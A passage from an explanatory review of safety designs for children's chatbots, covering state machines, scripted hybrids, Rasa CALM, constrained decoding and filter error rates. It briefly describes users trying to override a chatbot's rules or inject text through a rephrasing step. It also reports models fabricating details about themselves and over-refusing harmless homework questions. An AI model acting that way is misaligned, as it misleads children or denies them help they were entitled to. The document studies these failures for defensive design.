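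Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would have required about 30,000 clean replies. At the same number of replies per child, the study would have needed about 1,350 children. That is too many for a laboratory study, but a successful app would have more users than that even in a slow week.

These children were healthy, used ChaCha once, and had an adult supervising, and no formula corrects for the difference between them and other children. A child who talks to it alone every night may bring up quite different things after a month. The limit also applies only to GPT-4 as it was in 2023 with these instructions.

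### Did the state machine help?

Seo and colleagues write that changing the instruction by phase "significantly helped" to keep the conversation within their protocol. Their judgment carries some weight because they built the system and watched it improve. But the study with children didn't test a version without the state machine, so we can't tell how much of ChaCha's good behaviour came from the phases and how much came from GPT-4. GPT-4 might have done nearly as well with a decent summary of the protocol.

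The therapy chatbot trial by Elahimanesh and colleagues, who cite ChaCha as an earlier example of the approach, comes closest to the missing comparison. As the previous section reported, their version with states did not stay on topic significantly better than the single-block version. Users did find the version with states more natural, but it also had a long-term memory and chose exercises to suit the user's mood, while the single-block version assigned them on a fixed schedule. Any of these differences could explain why it felt more natural.

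The empathy scores are the most relevant to a chatbot like ChaCha. The plain model, with no therapeutic instructions, scored 3.90 out of 5, against 3.73 for the version with states and 3.44 for the version with its instructions in a single block. These differences were not significant either, but they don't support the idea that states make a chatbot more empathetic. The users were 17 to 73 years old.

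Elahimanesh and colleagues also write that ChaCha and similar designs offer "stronger guarantees of consistency, safety, and flexibility" than early rule-based therapy chatbots. These designs are certainly more flexible, but a chatbot that only plays stored lines has the stronger guarantee of consistency and safety. It rules out, for example, the changing stories that ChaCha told about itself.

*Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (Figueiredo, 2025) compared instructions written as a conversation tree with an unstructured baseline, using GPT-4o-mini and 1,200 simulated exchanges with children. That is much more text than ChaCha produced, but the tree was part of the instructions, so the model could ignore it, and no real children took part.

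*Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing* (2026) tested models that play fictional characters. When the program discarded the character's state after every step, the average score fell from 83.7 to 82.6. The advantage of explicit states over unstructured methods persisted with larger models, which is some evidence that states will still be useful as models improve. However, the 1.1-point drop is small, and playing a character well is not the same as being safe for an eight-year-old.

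A direct test of ChaCha's design would be fairly easy. Researchers could give a current model the same instructions, once in phases and once in a single block, run both versions on simulated children and count the replies that break the protocol. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in such replies from 2% to 1%, they would need about 2,300 replies from each version, by a standard calculation. That is around 100 conversations per version, or somewhat more to allow for correlated replies. The test would show whether the phases improve the model's replies, but not how real children react to them.

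### ARCH and Lilo

*Enhancing Pediatric Communication* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents ARCH, a later system developed from ChaCha's published code. ARCH is for children with cancer who don't tell their parents about pain or worries. The team first held design sessions with 12 such children, aged 9 to 12, and their parents. A state machine guides ARCH's Child Bot, which talks with the child, through three phases. The Child Bot first shares a problem of its own, such as hiding a stomach ache so as not to worry its parents. It then asks whether the child has had a similar experience and helps to find a solution. Finally, it turns the child's experience into a story. A second chatbot uses an anonymous version of the story to advise the parents.

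ChaCha made up experiences by accident, whereas ARCH's Child Bot is instructed to introduce itself as another child with cancer. At least the people who wrote those instructions chose this story and can be asked to defend it. The children in the design sessions had mostly wanted a companion who was also a patient, though wanting such a character in a drawing exercise differs from being told that a chatbot is ill.

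One transition in ARCH matters more than any in ChaCha because it determines whether the parents get a scenario based on their child's story. The Child Bot asks the child for permission to pass the story on, and if the child refuses, the scenario is based on the Child Bot's own story instead. If the system misreads a "no" as a "yes", the parents get a thinly disguised version of a story the child wanted to keep private. A button would be much safer here than a free-text answer because code can read a button press unambiguously.

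No child has tested ARCH in a published study. Fifteen specialists in the care of sick children, from the United States and Korea, tried it for 10 to 15 minutes while playing a child patient, and then again as the parent. Some doubted whether a conversation should always aim for a solution, since a child may not think there is a problem. The same objection applies to ChaCha's Find phase, which can't end until there is a solution for each emotion. Others worried about how the chatbot would handle strong feelings after drawing them out.

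One therapist wanted the chatbot to limit its time with a child by saying it had homework to do. A timer could enforce the limit, but the homework would be another made-up detail about the chatbot.

*Lilo*, the system for practising group chats, draws on ChaCha's design but drops the fixed graph. Two simulated children, Sagi and Reut, argue about a birthday party to which Sagi wants to invite only boys, and a mentor comments on what the real child writes. On every turn, a language model decides who replies, whether the mentor steps in and how stubborn the simulated children should be. Difficulty has four levels, from Intense down to Low, and the model is supposed to lower it by one level after two or three constructive messages.

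This rule is almost a state machine already, but for now it is only an instruction that the model usually follows. A few lines of code could ensure that the level never drops by more than one step, leaving the model to judge only whether a message was constructive.

*Lilo* had 28 participants aged 9 to 11, and the logs of 26 sessions contain 675 generated messages. If all of these messages had been harmless and independent, the upper limit on the rate of harmful messages would be 0.44%, only slightly lower than ChaCha's. The safety check that the paper describes looks for insults in the child's messages, but the risk from the generated messages deserves at least as much attention, because Sagi is instructed to be stubborn and provocative. The experimenter stayed on the video call throughout and was supposed to end each session after about 20 minutes, but the longest lasted 31 minutes.

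## Systems that leave the model less to write

In ChaCha, the model writes every reply. Other developers keep a human-written script and use the model only where the script is weak, such as when a child gives a one-word answer.

### Follow-up questions at a robotics camp

In *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection*, Sharma and colleagues report on their study at a two-week summer camp where children designed, built and programmed robots to present on a "robot runway". They built a chatbot that speaks as the child's own robot and asks about her goals and plans, what she got done that day, what she has changed and how she feels about the result.

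People wrote these questions, and a state machine sets their order. Some questions come with a menu, and the child's choice determines which branch she follows. Others need a free answer, and the model is used only for these.

1. The model reads the question and the answer and returns YES or NO, depending on whether the answer is relevant and detailed enough. Its instruction contains five to ten sample answers for that question, with reasons, and keywords to look for.
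2. After a YES, the machine goes on to the next question. After a NO, the model writes one follow-up question, based on the last ten turns.
3. The child answers, and the check runs again. After three follow-ups to the same question, the machine moves on whatever the child has written.

Sharma and colleagues gave the model only ten turns because models tend to drift in long conversations. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a server they controlled, so that the children's messages would not end up in a large company's training data. In preliminary tests, bigger models were hardly better at this narrow task.

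This design guarantees more than ChaCha's. Every child who finishes gets the authored questions on her branch, word for word and in the intended order. If the model misjudges an answer, she may miss a follow-up or get up to three unnecessary ones, but she can't end up on the wrong branch, because only the menus control branching. The cap on follow-ups also prevents the chatbot from getting stuck on a free-text question, which can happen in any of ChaCha's phases.

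Nine learners aged 9 to 13 used the chatbot for about six minutes each. Their conversations had 357 turns, 213 of them from the system. The model wrote only 24 of the system's turns, or about 11%. Learners saw an average of 2.66 model-written turns each, and two saw none.

The cap of three follow-ups per question would have allowed many more generated replies. The children gave 88 free answers, and if 24 of these were replies to follow-ups, the other 64 were replies to authored questions, about seven per child. A conversation could therefore contain around 21 generated replies. The design guarantees that limit, not the average of 2.66 observed with these nine children.

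Fewer generated replies mean fewer chances for a harmful one. If one in 1,000 were harmful, a child at the camp would have had a 0.3% chance of seeing one, compared with 2.3% if the model had written every turn. This assumes that follow-ups are no riskier than other replies, but they are probably riskier, because the model writes them only when a child has given a vague, odd or unwilling answer. The 24 replies are too few to tell. Even if all of them were harmless and independent, the 95% upper limit on the harmful rate would be about 12%.

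### The errors at the camp

Two of the researchers also judged the children's free answers themselves and compared their judgements with the model's.

| Researchers' judgement | Model asked for more | Model moved on |
|---|---|---|
| Answer was insufficient | 23 | 12 |
| Answer was sufficient | 1 | 55 |

(The counts add up to 91, three more than the number of free answers, so at least one of them must be slightly off.)

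The model accepted 12 of the 35 insufficient answers. When the chatbot asked one child "Why do you feel that way?", the child wrote "because", and the model treated this as a complete answer. Another child gave vague and loosely related answers throughout and never got a follow-up. These errors do little harm in a conversation about robots, but the same check would be a poor way to find out whether a child had answered a question about her safety.

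Nine of the 24 follow-ups led to a fuller answer. One child who had written only "coding" answered a follow-up with "I coded my robot to move and say word problems." But the study didn't include a version with follow-ups written in advance, and a fixed "Can you tell me a bit more?" might have worked nearly as well.

Of the other 15 follow-ups, the researchers classed four as out of context. In one, a child said they had worked on "your hair and your lashes", and the model replied, "That doesn't seem to be about what you worked on today." Almost any stock reply would have been better. Hair and lashes were a normal part of designing a robot at this camp, but the model treated the answer as off topic because it wasn't about code.

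The remaining 11 ignored the child's mood, most of them in a single conversation. In that one, the child wrote "leave me alone", and the next generated message began "I'm still here to help" and asked for one small thing about the child's day. The cap on follow-ups was of limited use because it resets with each new question. A cap for the whole conversation would have helped more, and so would a button for ending it.

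Several children found the chatbot repetitive. One said it "kept asking the same thing repeatedly, just in a different sentence", and another said, "like 10 questions, he asked me like 27". Others enjoyed the attention, and four responded well to its encouragement.

Children who answered well also missed out, because the system uses the model only for weak answers. The most thoughtful children therefore get the most scripted conversations. One child wanted to turn the robot into a "nonchalant monster" by covering it in fur. The answer passed the check, so the chatbot offered some encouragement but did not ask about the idea. The same child would have preferred to ask the robot questions, which the script didn't allow.

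Adults supervised all the activities, and the researchers monitored the model's replies during the conversations. They also kept the chatbot out of the robot-building sessions because they "could not fully guarantee the system's output". These precautions were sensible, but they mean the study can't show how the system would do with a child using it alone, even though the model wrote only 11% of the turns.

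### Dialogue that a model writes in advance

A developer can also use the model to generate all its text before any child uses the system. *Dialogic Learning in Child-Robot Interaction* (Malnatsky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by VU Amsterdam and the University of Twente in which a small humanoid robot called Leo talked about books with 100 children aged 9 to 11. Each child read a different book and had four weekly sessions with Leo.

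People designed the structure of the sessions and wrote the greetings, general chat and reading tips. They left blanks for questions, opinions and jokes about each child's book. The blanks needed more than 1,000 personalised lines, so the team had a language model write them from basic information about the book and a short profile of the child. A child who liked adventure might be asked, "If you could fly like Peter Pan, where would you go first?"

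A separate language model call then scored each line for appropriateness, accuracy, relevance and three other qualities. Human moderators made the final decision and could edit a line or have the model write a new one. For example, the scoring model gave a low score to a pun about pirates speaking "Arrrr-chaic English" because it was too complicated for the children, and a moderator asked for a replacement.

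No model writes anything during the sessions. The children can hear only lines from a finite list prepared beforehand, which makes it possible to guarantee the wording, as it was for Hello Barbie. How good that guarantee is depends on how carefully the moderators read the lines. Malnatsky and colleagues write that moderators concentrated on lines with low scores, while "high-scoring content was only glanced through". For most high-scoring lines, the main safeguard was therefore the score itself, which came from another model.

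The team considered this necessary because there were over 2,000 lines to check. At ten seconds a line, the rate used earlier for Hello Barbie, one person could read them all in under six hours. Checking them against the books would take much longer, and this is probably where the review is weakest. The model that wrote the lines had only a summary of each book, and the moderators didn't have to know all 100 books. If Leo praised the hero of a lesser-known novel for a trick that isn't in the book, the child might be the only one able to notice.

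Leo also can't adapt to an answer that nobody prepared for. In the published example, a boy, Jip, says he loved the scene where Peter Pan flies, and Leo responds with a line from the list, "I know, right?" That reply would be odd for a child who was scared of heights. Malnatsky and colleagues hope to add some live adaptation eventually, in tightly controlled settings. Their early impression was that the children liked the conversations and felt that Leo knew them, but the researchers had not finished analysing the results.

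*Keeping the Conversation on Track*, a research plan by Vrins published by a project at Utrecht University, would leave somewhat more to the model. The robot's dialogue would be partly scripted, and a model would judge the child's interest from her language, suggest the next topic and hold short conversations of its own. If the suggested topics came from an approved list, code could guarantee that the robot never proposes anything else. The short conversations would have no such protection, because the model would write them live.

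*ELLA* (2026) describes a home robot that helps young children learn language. The robot's first question in each part of a session is scripted, and a language model writes every reply after that. The model must choose the robot's gestures and facial expressions from a fixed set, which makes planning faster and more reliable. Developers can therefore review all the gestures and expressions in advance, but not all the replies.

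### Rasa CALM

Leo's approach works when the developers know the child and the book in advance. CALM, a framework from Rasa, keeps the prewritten lines but has a model interpret each message as it arrives. Rasa sells software for building business chatbots, so its examples come from banking, but a developer could use the same method for a children's app.

*Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which the developer writes a "flow" for each task, listing the information the chatbot has to collect and the actions it should take. The model reads the conversation and translates the latest message into commands from a list of seven. The commands start or cancel a flow, fill in a piece of information, ask which of several flows the user means, request a human, look up an answer or mark the message as small talk. Ordinary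 code checks the commands, carries out the flow and sends a prewritten line.

Suppose a story app has a flow called *tell_story*, which needs an animal. A child writes "can it be about my bunny", and the model produces two commands, *StartFlow(tell_story)* and *SetSlot(animal, rabbit)*. The code fills in the animal and shows "Here is a story about a rabbit." People would have written and approved the story beforehand.

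A language model is much better at this kind of interpretation than Hello Barbie's keyword lists were. In one of Bocklisch and colleagues' examples, a chatbot asks whether a traveller is flying economy class, and the traveller answers "sadly", which the model correctly records as a yes. It can also handle a message in which the user corrects an earlier answer and asks for something new.

The commands can't remove or rewrite a flow, so a user who tells the model to ignore its rules can't make it skip a step. Someone who tries this in a children's app could at worst trigger a permitted command at the wrong time. But one of the commands fills in blanks, so guaranteeing the wording also requires the developer to limit each blank to an approved list.

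Bocklisch and colleagues tested CALM on 71 sample conversations with a banking chatbot. The CALM version passed 95.8% of them, while a version built with Rasa's older method, which assigns each message to a fixed category, passed 47.9%. The developers had these tests while they built both versions. The tests also vary what users do more than how they phrase it, and with seven-year-olds the phrasing is likely to be harder to handle.

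If the developer writes the lines and limits each blank to a fixed set of values, CALM guarantees both order and wording. Like every design that picks from a list, it doesn't guarantee that the model picks the right line. The child also can't get help with anything the developer hasn't written a flow for. According to Rasa, the command for handing over to a human only tells users by default that the chatbot can't help them, and the developer has to arrange for a real person.

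### How rephrasing brings generated text back

Authored lines can sound stiff, so Rasa offers an optional component, off by default, that uses a language model to reword them before the user sees them. It might change "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" to "Unfortunately, I cannot help you add users to your card", which is more helpful.

The flows run as before, and any proof about their order still holds. But the wording is no longer guaranteed, because the approved line is now only part of the model's input. Rasa's documentation for the component, *Contextual Response Rephraser*, warns that the model may slightly change the meaning. In one known fault, a standard closing line can come out as a rewording of the chatbot's previous answer. The input also includes the user's messages, so a user might get the model to produce something the developer never intended, such as "i am a teapot",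 Rasa's example.

A small change in meaning could matter a lot to a child. If she has just mentioned her father several times, the model might turn "Please talk to a grown-up you trust" into "Please talk to your dad", which carries the same risk as the advice in ChaCha's Share phase. Rasa suggests a low temperature, which makes such changes rarer. An output filter could catch some of them, but it would also make errors.

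The model rewords a developer's own lines only if the developer marks them for rewording, so a children's app could keep its safety messages fixed and let the model vary its compliments. But once the component is on, it also rewords Rasa's standard replies for situations such as corrections and misunderstandings, unless the developer replaces them. A developer who turned it on for a single greeting could therefore end up with generated text when the conversation goes wrong.

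CALM declines small talk by default, but a developer can let a model answer freely, at the risk that it will stray outside the chatbot's subject. Rasa's *Chitchat and Small Talk* shows how to set this up as another case of rewording, in which the authored line is an empty string and the model "rephrases" it into a complete reply.

Rasa's *Intentless Policy* calls it safest to send a vetted answer rather than a generated one on high-stakes topics, and advises writing answers that make sense on their own instead of a bare "yes" or "no". This is good advice for children's chatbots too. If a child asks whether she can take another of her brother's tablets and the system picks the wrong answer, "Yes, that's fine!" could be disastrous. If the wrong answer were "Yes, you can use your tablet for another ten minutes", an adult would see that it was about something else, though a child might not.

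### Statecharts with a model-written plan

A language model can also write the plan that a rule-based system follows, instead of generating the replies itself. In *Combining Information State Update, Harel Statecharts and LLMs*, Maraev, Berman and Larsson (2025) prefer this approach because it is difficult or impossible to guarantee that safeguards on a live model always work.

Their system is a statechart, a finite-state machine in which states can contain smaller states and several can be active at once. One part handles listening, another handles speaking, and a third keeps a record of the conversation, including unanswered questions. Hand-written rules update the record and choose the next step, as in the information-state systems described earlier.

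The rules require information about the subject, which a language model can supply in advance. Maraev and colleagues gave GPT-4o a short sample conversation about finding a lecture room and a description of the format they needed. GPT-4o produced a plan (find out which course, find out which day, look up the room) and a small database. The resulting system passed an automated test without errors.

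GPT-4o nevertheless made a mistake in the plan by labelling everything as a course, including Thursday and room G212. If the system asks "Which course?" and the user says "Thursday", the rules will accept the answer as relevant. The test missed this, presumably because the sample conversation didn't include such an exchange, but the researchers could see the mistake in the roughly twenty-line file. A mistake in a plan written in advance affects every user until someone corrects it, whereas a live model might make a mistake once and leave nothing to correct.

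This design guarantees that the system follows the written rules and a plan that people can read before anyone uses it. Proving something about every possible conversation would be harder, because the list of open questions has no fixed length in the published code, so the states may not be finite. Maraev and colleagues have not tested the system with users. Their demonstration covers only conversations that amount to filling in a form, so the system could tell a child where her class is but could not talk with her about a rabbit's death.

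### When no category fits

Any design that sorts messages into categories needs a reply for messages that fit none of them. Telephone systems gave a prewritten reply and repeated the question. Developers can now let a language model answer instead, which is tempting because "Sorry, I didn't understand" annoys users.

Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025), in *Controlled Yet Natural*, tried this in Lilobot (a different system from *Lilo*), a training program for volunteers at a Dutch children's helpline. Lilobot simulates a bullied child, and its users are all adults learning to be counsellors.

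In the original version, a classifier assigns the trainee's message to one of 38 categories, such as asking how the child feels. The message changes the simulated child's beliefs, such as whether the counsellor can be trusted, and the program selects one of four prewritten replies. If no category fits, the simulated child repeats what it currently wants, for example "I want you to call my school."

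The newer version uses a language model for all of this except the beliefs and goals, which rules still control. When a category fits, the model writes a reply using the four authored ones as examples. When none fits, a component called Bypass has the model write a reply without examples.

The authored replies cover the messages the designers expected. Bypass handles the rest, so the model has the most freedom when it has the least guidance. An unexpected message also skips the step that would have updated the simulated child's beliefs, so the rules have no record of it, even if it was important.

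This is a reasonable trade-off for training adults, because a strange reply from Bypass only makes a practice session slightly odd. Four raters gave the generated replies an average of 6.30 out of 7 and the authored ones 6.28, though they rated only 24 replies and often disagreed. In a second study, 37 adults recruited online played the counsellor with both versions, and 26 preferred the one with the language model. The participants also found it more believable. Al Owayyed and colleagues did not test Bypass separately, so some of the preference may come from the better replies to ordinary messages.

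With a real child, the same component would be much riskier. The share of generated text is a poor measure of risk when the model gets all the hardest cases. Suppose a chatbot has human-written replies for 95% of children's messages and leaves the rest to a model. Indirect disclosures of abuse tend to fit no category, so the model might well answer most of them.

A pre-written fallback would guarantee the wording but make the child feel that nobody is listening. It would be more useful than a request to rephrase if it mentioned a helpline or a teacher, like the fixed line suggested earlier for the greeting.

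### State machines that exist only in the training data

A state machine can also influence a chatbot without being part of it. *A Factual and Child Centric LLM Based Chatbot*, a thesis from the American University of Beirut, describes a chatbot that answers children's questions about science and related subjects and can also talk about feelings. Models sometimes steer a child from facts to feelings when the child hasn't asked. The thesis therefore uses a workflow inspired by finite-state machines to create sample conversations in which facts and feelings stay separate and only the child switches between them.

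After training on these conversations, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, could follow the intended flow, which it had failed to do before. Compressing it to four bits per weight made it less than 4% worse. A billion weights at four bits each take up about half a gigabyte, so a model like this could plausibly run inside a toy, and the child's messages would not have to leave the house.

But the training data does not guarantee the order of the conversation. Training makes the permitted transitions more likely, but afterwards no table of states remains and no code can reject a wrong move. A model trained on thousands of conversations in which only the child changes the subject may still change the subject itself, and no part of the chatbot will detect the error.

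Running the state machine alongside the trained model would restore the guarantee about the order of the conversation, but it would not guarantee the wording.

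## Methods that restrict or check the text itself

Besides adding a state layer, developers can block certain tokens while the model is writing, have a classifier check each finished reply, or reject replies that are too unlike a body of approved text. These methods don't affect the proof about order, but some come much closer than others to a guarantee about wording.

### Constrained decoding

In constrained decoding, before the program picks each token, it sets the probability of any token that would break a chosen pattern to zero. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) shows how to do this quickly with a finite-state machine.

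This machine is separate from the state layer. Its inputs are the characters of the reply, and its states record how much of the pattern the reply has completed. Some states are accepting, which means that the text so far is a full match. Here is a small pattern for the Story state of the four-state chatbot, with "or" marking a choice:

The (fox or owl) (hid or slept).

If each word is one token, and so is the full stop, the machine needs five states.

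| State | Text so far | Permitted next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | "The" |
| 1 | The | "fox", "owl" |
| 2 | The fox, *or* The owl | "hid", "slept" |
| 3 | for example, The fox hid | "." |
| 4 (accepting) | for example, The fox hid. | the token that ends the reply |

Suppose the model has written "The" and gives "wolf" a probability of 0.50, "fox" 0.15 and "owl" 0.05, with the rest spread over other tokens. The program removes every token except "fox" and "owl", so "wolf" can't be chosen, however high its probability. The two remaining probabilities add up to 0.20. The program divides each by that total, so "fox" gets 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75 and "owl" gets 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25.

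Real tokens are often pieces of words, so the program also has to look ahead. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines a state as live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and dead if none does. The program permits token *w* in state *q* only when T(*q*, *w*) is live, where T(*q*, *w*) is the state the machine reaches from *q* after reading all the characters of *w*. After "The", it would permit the piece "f", because "ox" can still follow, but not "fr", because neither animal starts that way.

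Earlier programs typically tested the whole vocabulary at every step, which for GPT-2 means 50,257 tokens. Willard and Louf's method goes through the vocabulary once, before any conversation, and stores a list of permitted tokens for each state. During the conversation, the program only looks up the list for the current state, so the average amount of computation per step doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary.

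This pattern guarantees the wording by limiting the set of texts that the model can produce in the state, Out(*q*) in the earlier notation, to four sentences, whatever the child writes and whichever model the developer uses. However, Willard and Louf's procedure stops after a set number of tokens even if the pattern is incomplete. "You can eat the berries if a grown-up has checked them" would be dangerous if it stopped after "berries". The program should therefore send a reply only if the machine has reached an accepting state.

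A looser pattern guarantees much less. In one demonstration, Willard and Louf asked a small model for the year the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. Without a pattern, it wrote "about 1895 in Mille Medad, near Paris". With a pattern that allowed only 19 followed by two digits, it wrote 1952. Chomsky was born in 1928. The pattern guaranteed a year in the 1900s but not the correct one, and a child would be more likely to believe 1952 than the obvious nonsense it replaced. A current model would get the year right, but only because it has learned more.

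A pattern guarantees acceptable meaning only if every text that matches it is acceptable, and someone has to check that. A person can read four possible sentences in a few seconds, but a pattern with five blanks and 20 possible words for each allows 3.2 million sentences, which would take 37 days of nonstop reading at one per second. Checking the 100 words separately would be quick, but it would miss unsuitable combinations. For example, "ate" and "rabbit" are both fine for a seven-year-old, but "The fox ate the rabbit" may not be.

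A pattern that people can review in full is a script in compact notation. If a language model made the choices, as in Rasa's CALM, they would probably suit the conversation better than Hello Barbie's choices based on keyword lists did.

The program must pick a permitted token even when none is suitable. If a girl writes that a fox took her rabbit, the model may give nearly all its probability to replies that begin "I'm so sorry", leaving the permitted tokens with perhaps one part in a million between them. The program scales that total up to 100%, and the girl reads "The fox slept." A developer could have the program check the total before scaling it and show a prewritten line of sympathy when it is tiny.

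Patterns can also forbid text. If a machine accepts only text that doesn't contain the word "died", that word will never appear. But the chatbot could still write a frightening sentence about death without that word, and the ban would also block "I'm sorry that your rabbit died."

Constrained decoding may be most useful for text that the child never reads. At the robotics camp, a model returned YES or NO to the state machine, and in Rasa's CALM a model produces commands. A pattern can guarantee that the code receives an answer it can handle, but the model can still answer YES when it should have answered NO. Willard and Louf extend the method to grammars with nested parts, which covers the formats that programs use to exchange data.

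### Classifiers before and after the model

Most developers who let the model write freely add classifiers. An input classifier checks the child's message before it reaches the model, and an output classifier checks the model's reply before the child gets it. If either flags something, the code can play an authored line, have the model try again or alert an adult.

NVIDIA's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails lets developers add such checks. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) describes its three kinds of "rails". Topical rails keep a conversation on chosen subjects, safety rails are meant to prevent misinformation and inappropriate content, and security rails stop the model from running malicious code or calling outside programs in risky ways. A developer could use a topical rail to keep the Animals state on animals.

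A topical rail can fail to keep a conversation on topic because it depends on correctly identifying what a sentence is about. According to the survey, guardrails also usually work through instructions to the model, which guarantee nothing. The toolkit's paper, *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), advises developers to test their rails thoroughly before release, especially the safety rails.

A classifier's miss rate is the share of unsafe texts it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Developers can usually lower one rate by letting the other rise.

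### Measured miss rates and false alarms

*YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of such filters on young people's conversations. Fifteen Americans aged 13 to 21 shared 344 of their conversations with ChatGPT, Character.ai and other chatbots. The researchers split these into snippets, mostly one message and one reply, and labelled each as risky or not. They used language models to write further conversations covering rarer risks. The test had 2,921 snippets, of which 797 were real and 1,852 were risky. The researchers ran five existing filters on them, along with their own, also called YouthSafe, which they had trained on the rest of the collection.

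| Filter | Risky snippets missed | Harmless snippets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 95% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 92% | 1% |
| Perspective API | 77% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 56% | 10% |
| Aegis | 34% | 23% |
| YouthSafe | 11% | 21% |

(The right-hand column follows from the paper's figures for precision, which is the share of flagged snippets that were really risky.)

The two filters that find most of the risks also flag more than one harmless snippet in five, while the two that rarely flag harmless snippets find almost none of the risks. Companies built the existing filters mainly for open abuse, violence and sexual content, but many of the risks here are subtler, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to depend on it. YouthSafe also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young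 people, reports that the best moderation system in a 2025 test missed about one in three risky interactions, which matches the result for Aegis.

As with the invented abuse detector earlier, a flag is less likely to be right when risks are rarer. YouthSafe's precision was 88% on a test set in which 63% of the snippets were risky. In the real conversations that the young people shared, 23% of the snippets were risky, and with the same error rates only about 56% of the flags would be right. If one reply in 1,000 is unsafe, which seems more plausible for a story app, fewer than one flag in 200 would be right.

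*Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026), the newest study, tested three Llama Guard models on 65 unsafe and 65 safe requests about schoolwork. Another model wrote the requests, basing the unsafe ones on 13 reported incidents. The result is worse than earlier ones in one respect, because the filters caught only 48% to 51% of the unsafe requests. The best filter was right on 72% of all requests, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 7%. However, more than half of the unsafe requests were about cheating, and a filter built to detect violence would not be expected to catch "Find me a way to cheat on the upcoming math test using AI". The result mainly shows that developers have to check whether a filter's list of dangers matches their own.

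Yu and colleagues' participants were all 13 or older. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) reports how well eight language models detected harmful replies to prompts for younger children, aged 7 to 12. The models missed 7% to 17% of the harmful replies, and 15% to 25% of the replies they flagged were harmless. These rates are based on few cases, because there were only 100 prompts for this age group and most replies were harmless.

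Arif and colleagues trained a small filter for ages 7 to 11, KIDGuardLlama, to score replies from 1 to 5 as a much larger model would. Its scores were within one point of the larger model's in 96% of cases. The filter imitates the larger model well, but nobody has calibrated that model's scores against those of human experts, so the 96% figure doesn't show how often the filter misses unsuitable replies.

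### How much unsafe text reaches the filter

Several better-known child-safety tests measure the model's own replies rather than a filter, so they show how much a filter would still have to catch. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) tested six models on 299 questions that a child should not get a straight answer to, such as whether to microwave a phone to recharge it. GPT-4o-mini refused 4.3% of them when it was told only that it was a teaching assistant for children, and 97.0% when it was told to help 12-year-olds with maths and answer nothing irrelevant.

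A further sentence reminding the model to keep its replies safe and suitable for the child lowered the refusal rate to 89.3%. For another model, o3-mini, the rate fell from 76.6% to 44.1%. The reminder may have led the models to answer carefully instead of refusing, but a test that counts refusals can't distinguish careful answers from careless ones.

Jiao and colleagues had people judge models' replies to 200 prompts for children and teenagers. The share judged safe ranged from 71.5% for Mistral-7B to 95.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models are well out of date, and newer tests cover more types of risk. *SproutBench* (2025) covers 20, and KORA, described in Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, covers 25. The 32 models tested with KORA failed nearly half of the scenarios on average.

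Such tests use deliberately hard cases, so a 50% failure rate doesn't mean that half of all ordinary chats go wrong. But hard cases do come up in real use. Khoo and colleagues also read school chatbot logs containing more than 26,000 messages. Alongside insults and questions about sex, they found that one child had asked, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?", which contains no word that anybody would put on a blocklist.

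### What happens to a blocked reply

False alarms also do harm. A filter may flag the harmless question "How can I not bomb the test at school?" because of the word "bomb" (*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, 2026). In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT through a child's account and found that it often refused harmless homework questions about anatomy, slurs in historical texts and how to avoid getting hacked. It still occasionally gave unsuitable replies, mostly on health and sexual topics. It did not notify the parents' account of the harmless questions it had refused.

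On serious subjects, a bare refusal can be the worst outcome. Arif and colleagues found that when models had no indication that the user was a child, 84% of their replies about self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance. An output filter that replaces a clumsy but kind reply with "I can't talk about that" would also leave the child without adequate guidance.

*CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes that a language model rewrite replies to teenagers that are unsafe or bare refusals, following rules for one of five subjects, such as self-harm or drugs. The classifier that picks the subject is right about 85% of the time, so roughly one rewrite in seven would follow the wrong rules if the classifier is equally accurate on flagged replies. The rewrite is also generated text, so it has the same weakness as Rasa's reworded lines.

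### How small error rates add up

Suppose that, after all checks, one reply in 1,000 is unsafe and still reaches the child. If the replies are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply among *n* is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The chance of at least one unsafe reply is 2.2% over 22 replies, about as many as a child got from ChaCha in one session. It rises to 48% over 660 replies, or one such session a day for 30 days. To lower the monthly chance to 1%, the developer would need a rate of about one unsafe reply in 66,000. By the rule of thumb from the introduction, demonstrating that rate would take nearly 200,000 test replies with none unsafe.

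If the model produces one unsafe reply in 1,000 and a filter misses 11% of them, as YouthSafe did, the filter cuts the chance that the child sees at least one in a month from 48% to about 7%. With YouthSafe's false-alarm rate, it would also wrongly block nearly 140 of the 660 replies to the child. Ordinary talk about animals would probably set it off less often than the teenagers' conversations did, but even at a 1% rate, it would wrongly block a reply in one conversation in five.

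Filters tend to miss the same things, so adding a second one helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, Aegis and YouthSafe would together miss less than 4%, given miss rates of 34% and 11%. But a text that gets past one filter because the danger is subtle will often get past the next. Yu and colleagues found that all the existing filters did badly on manipulation, bad advice, privacy and harm to a young person's development. On developmental harm, they missed between 57% and 100%, and even YouthSafe missed 17%.

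As with ChaCha, the replies aren't independent, because one bad reply makes another more likely. In the extreme case, one conversation in 1,000 is unsafe from start to finish and all others are fine. The average is still one unsafe reply in 1,000, but the chance that a child gets an unsafe reply in a month drops from 48% to 3%, and the few children who do get one will read 22 in a row.

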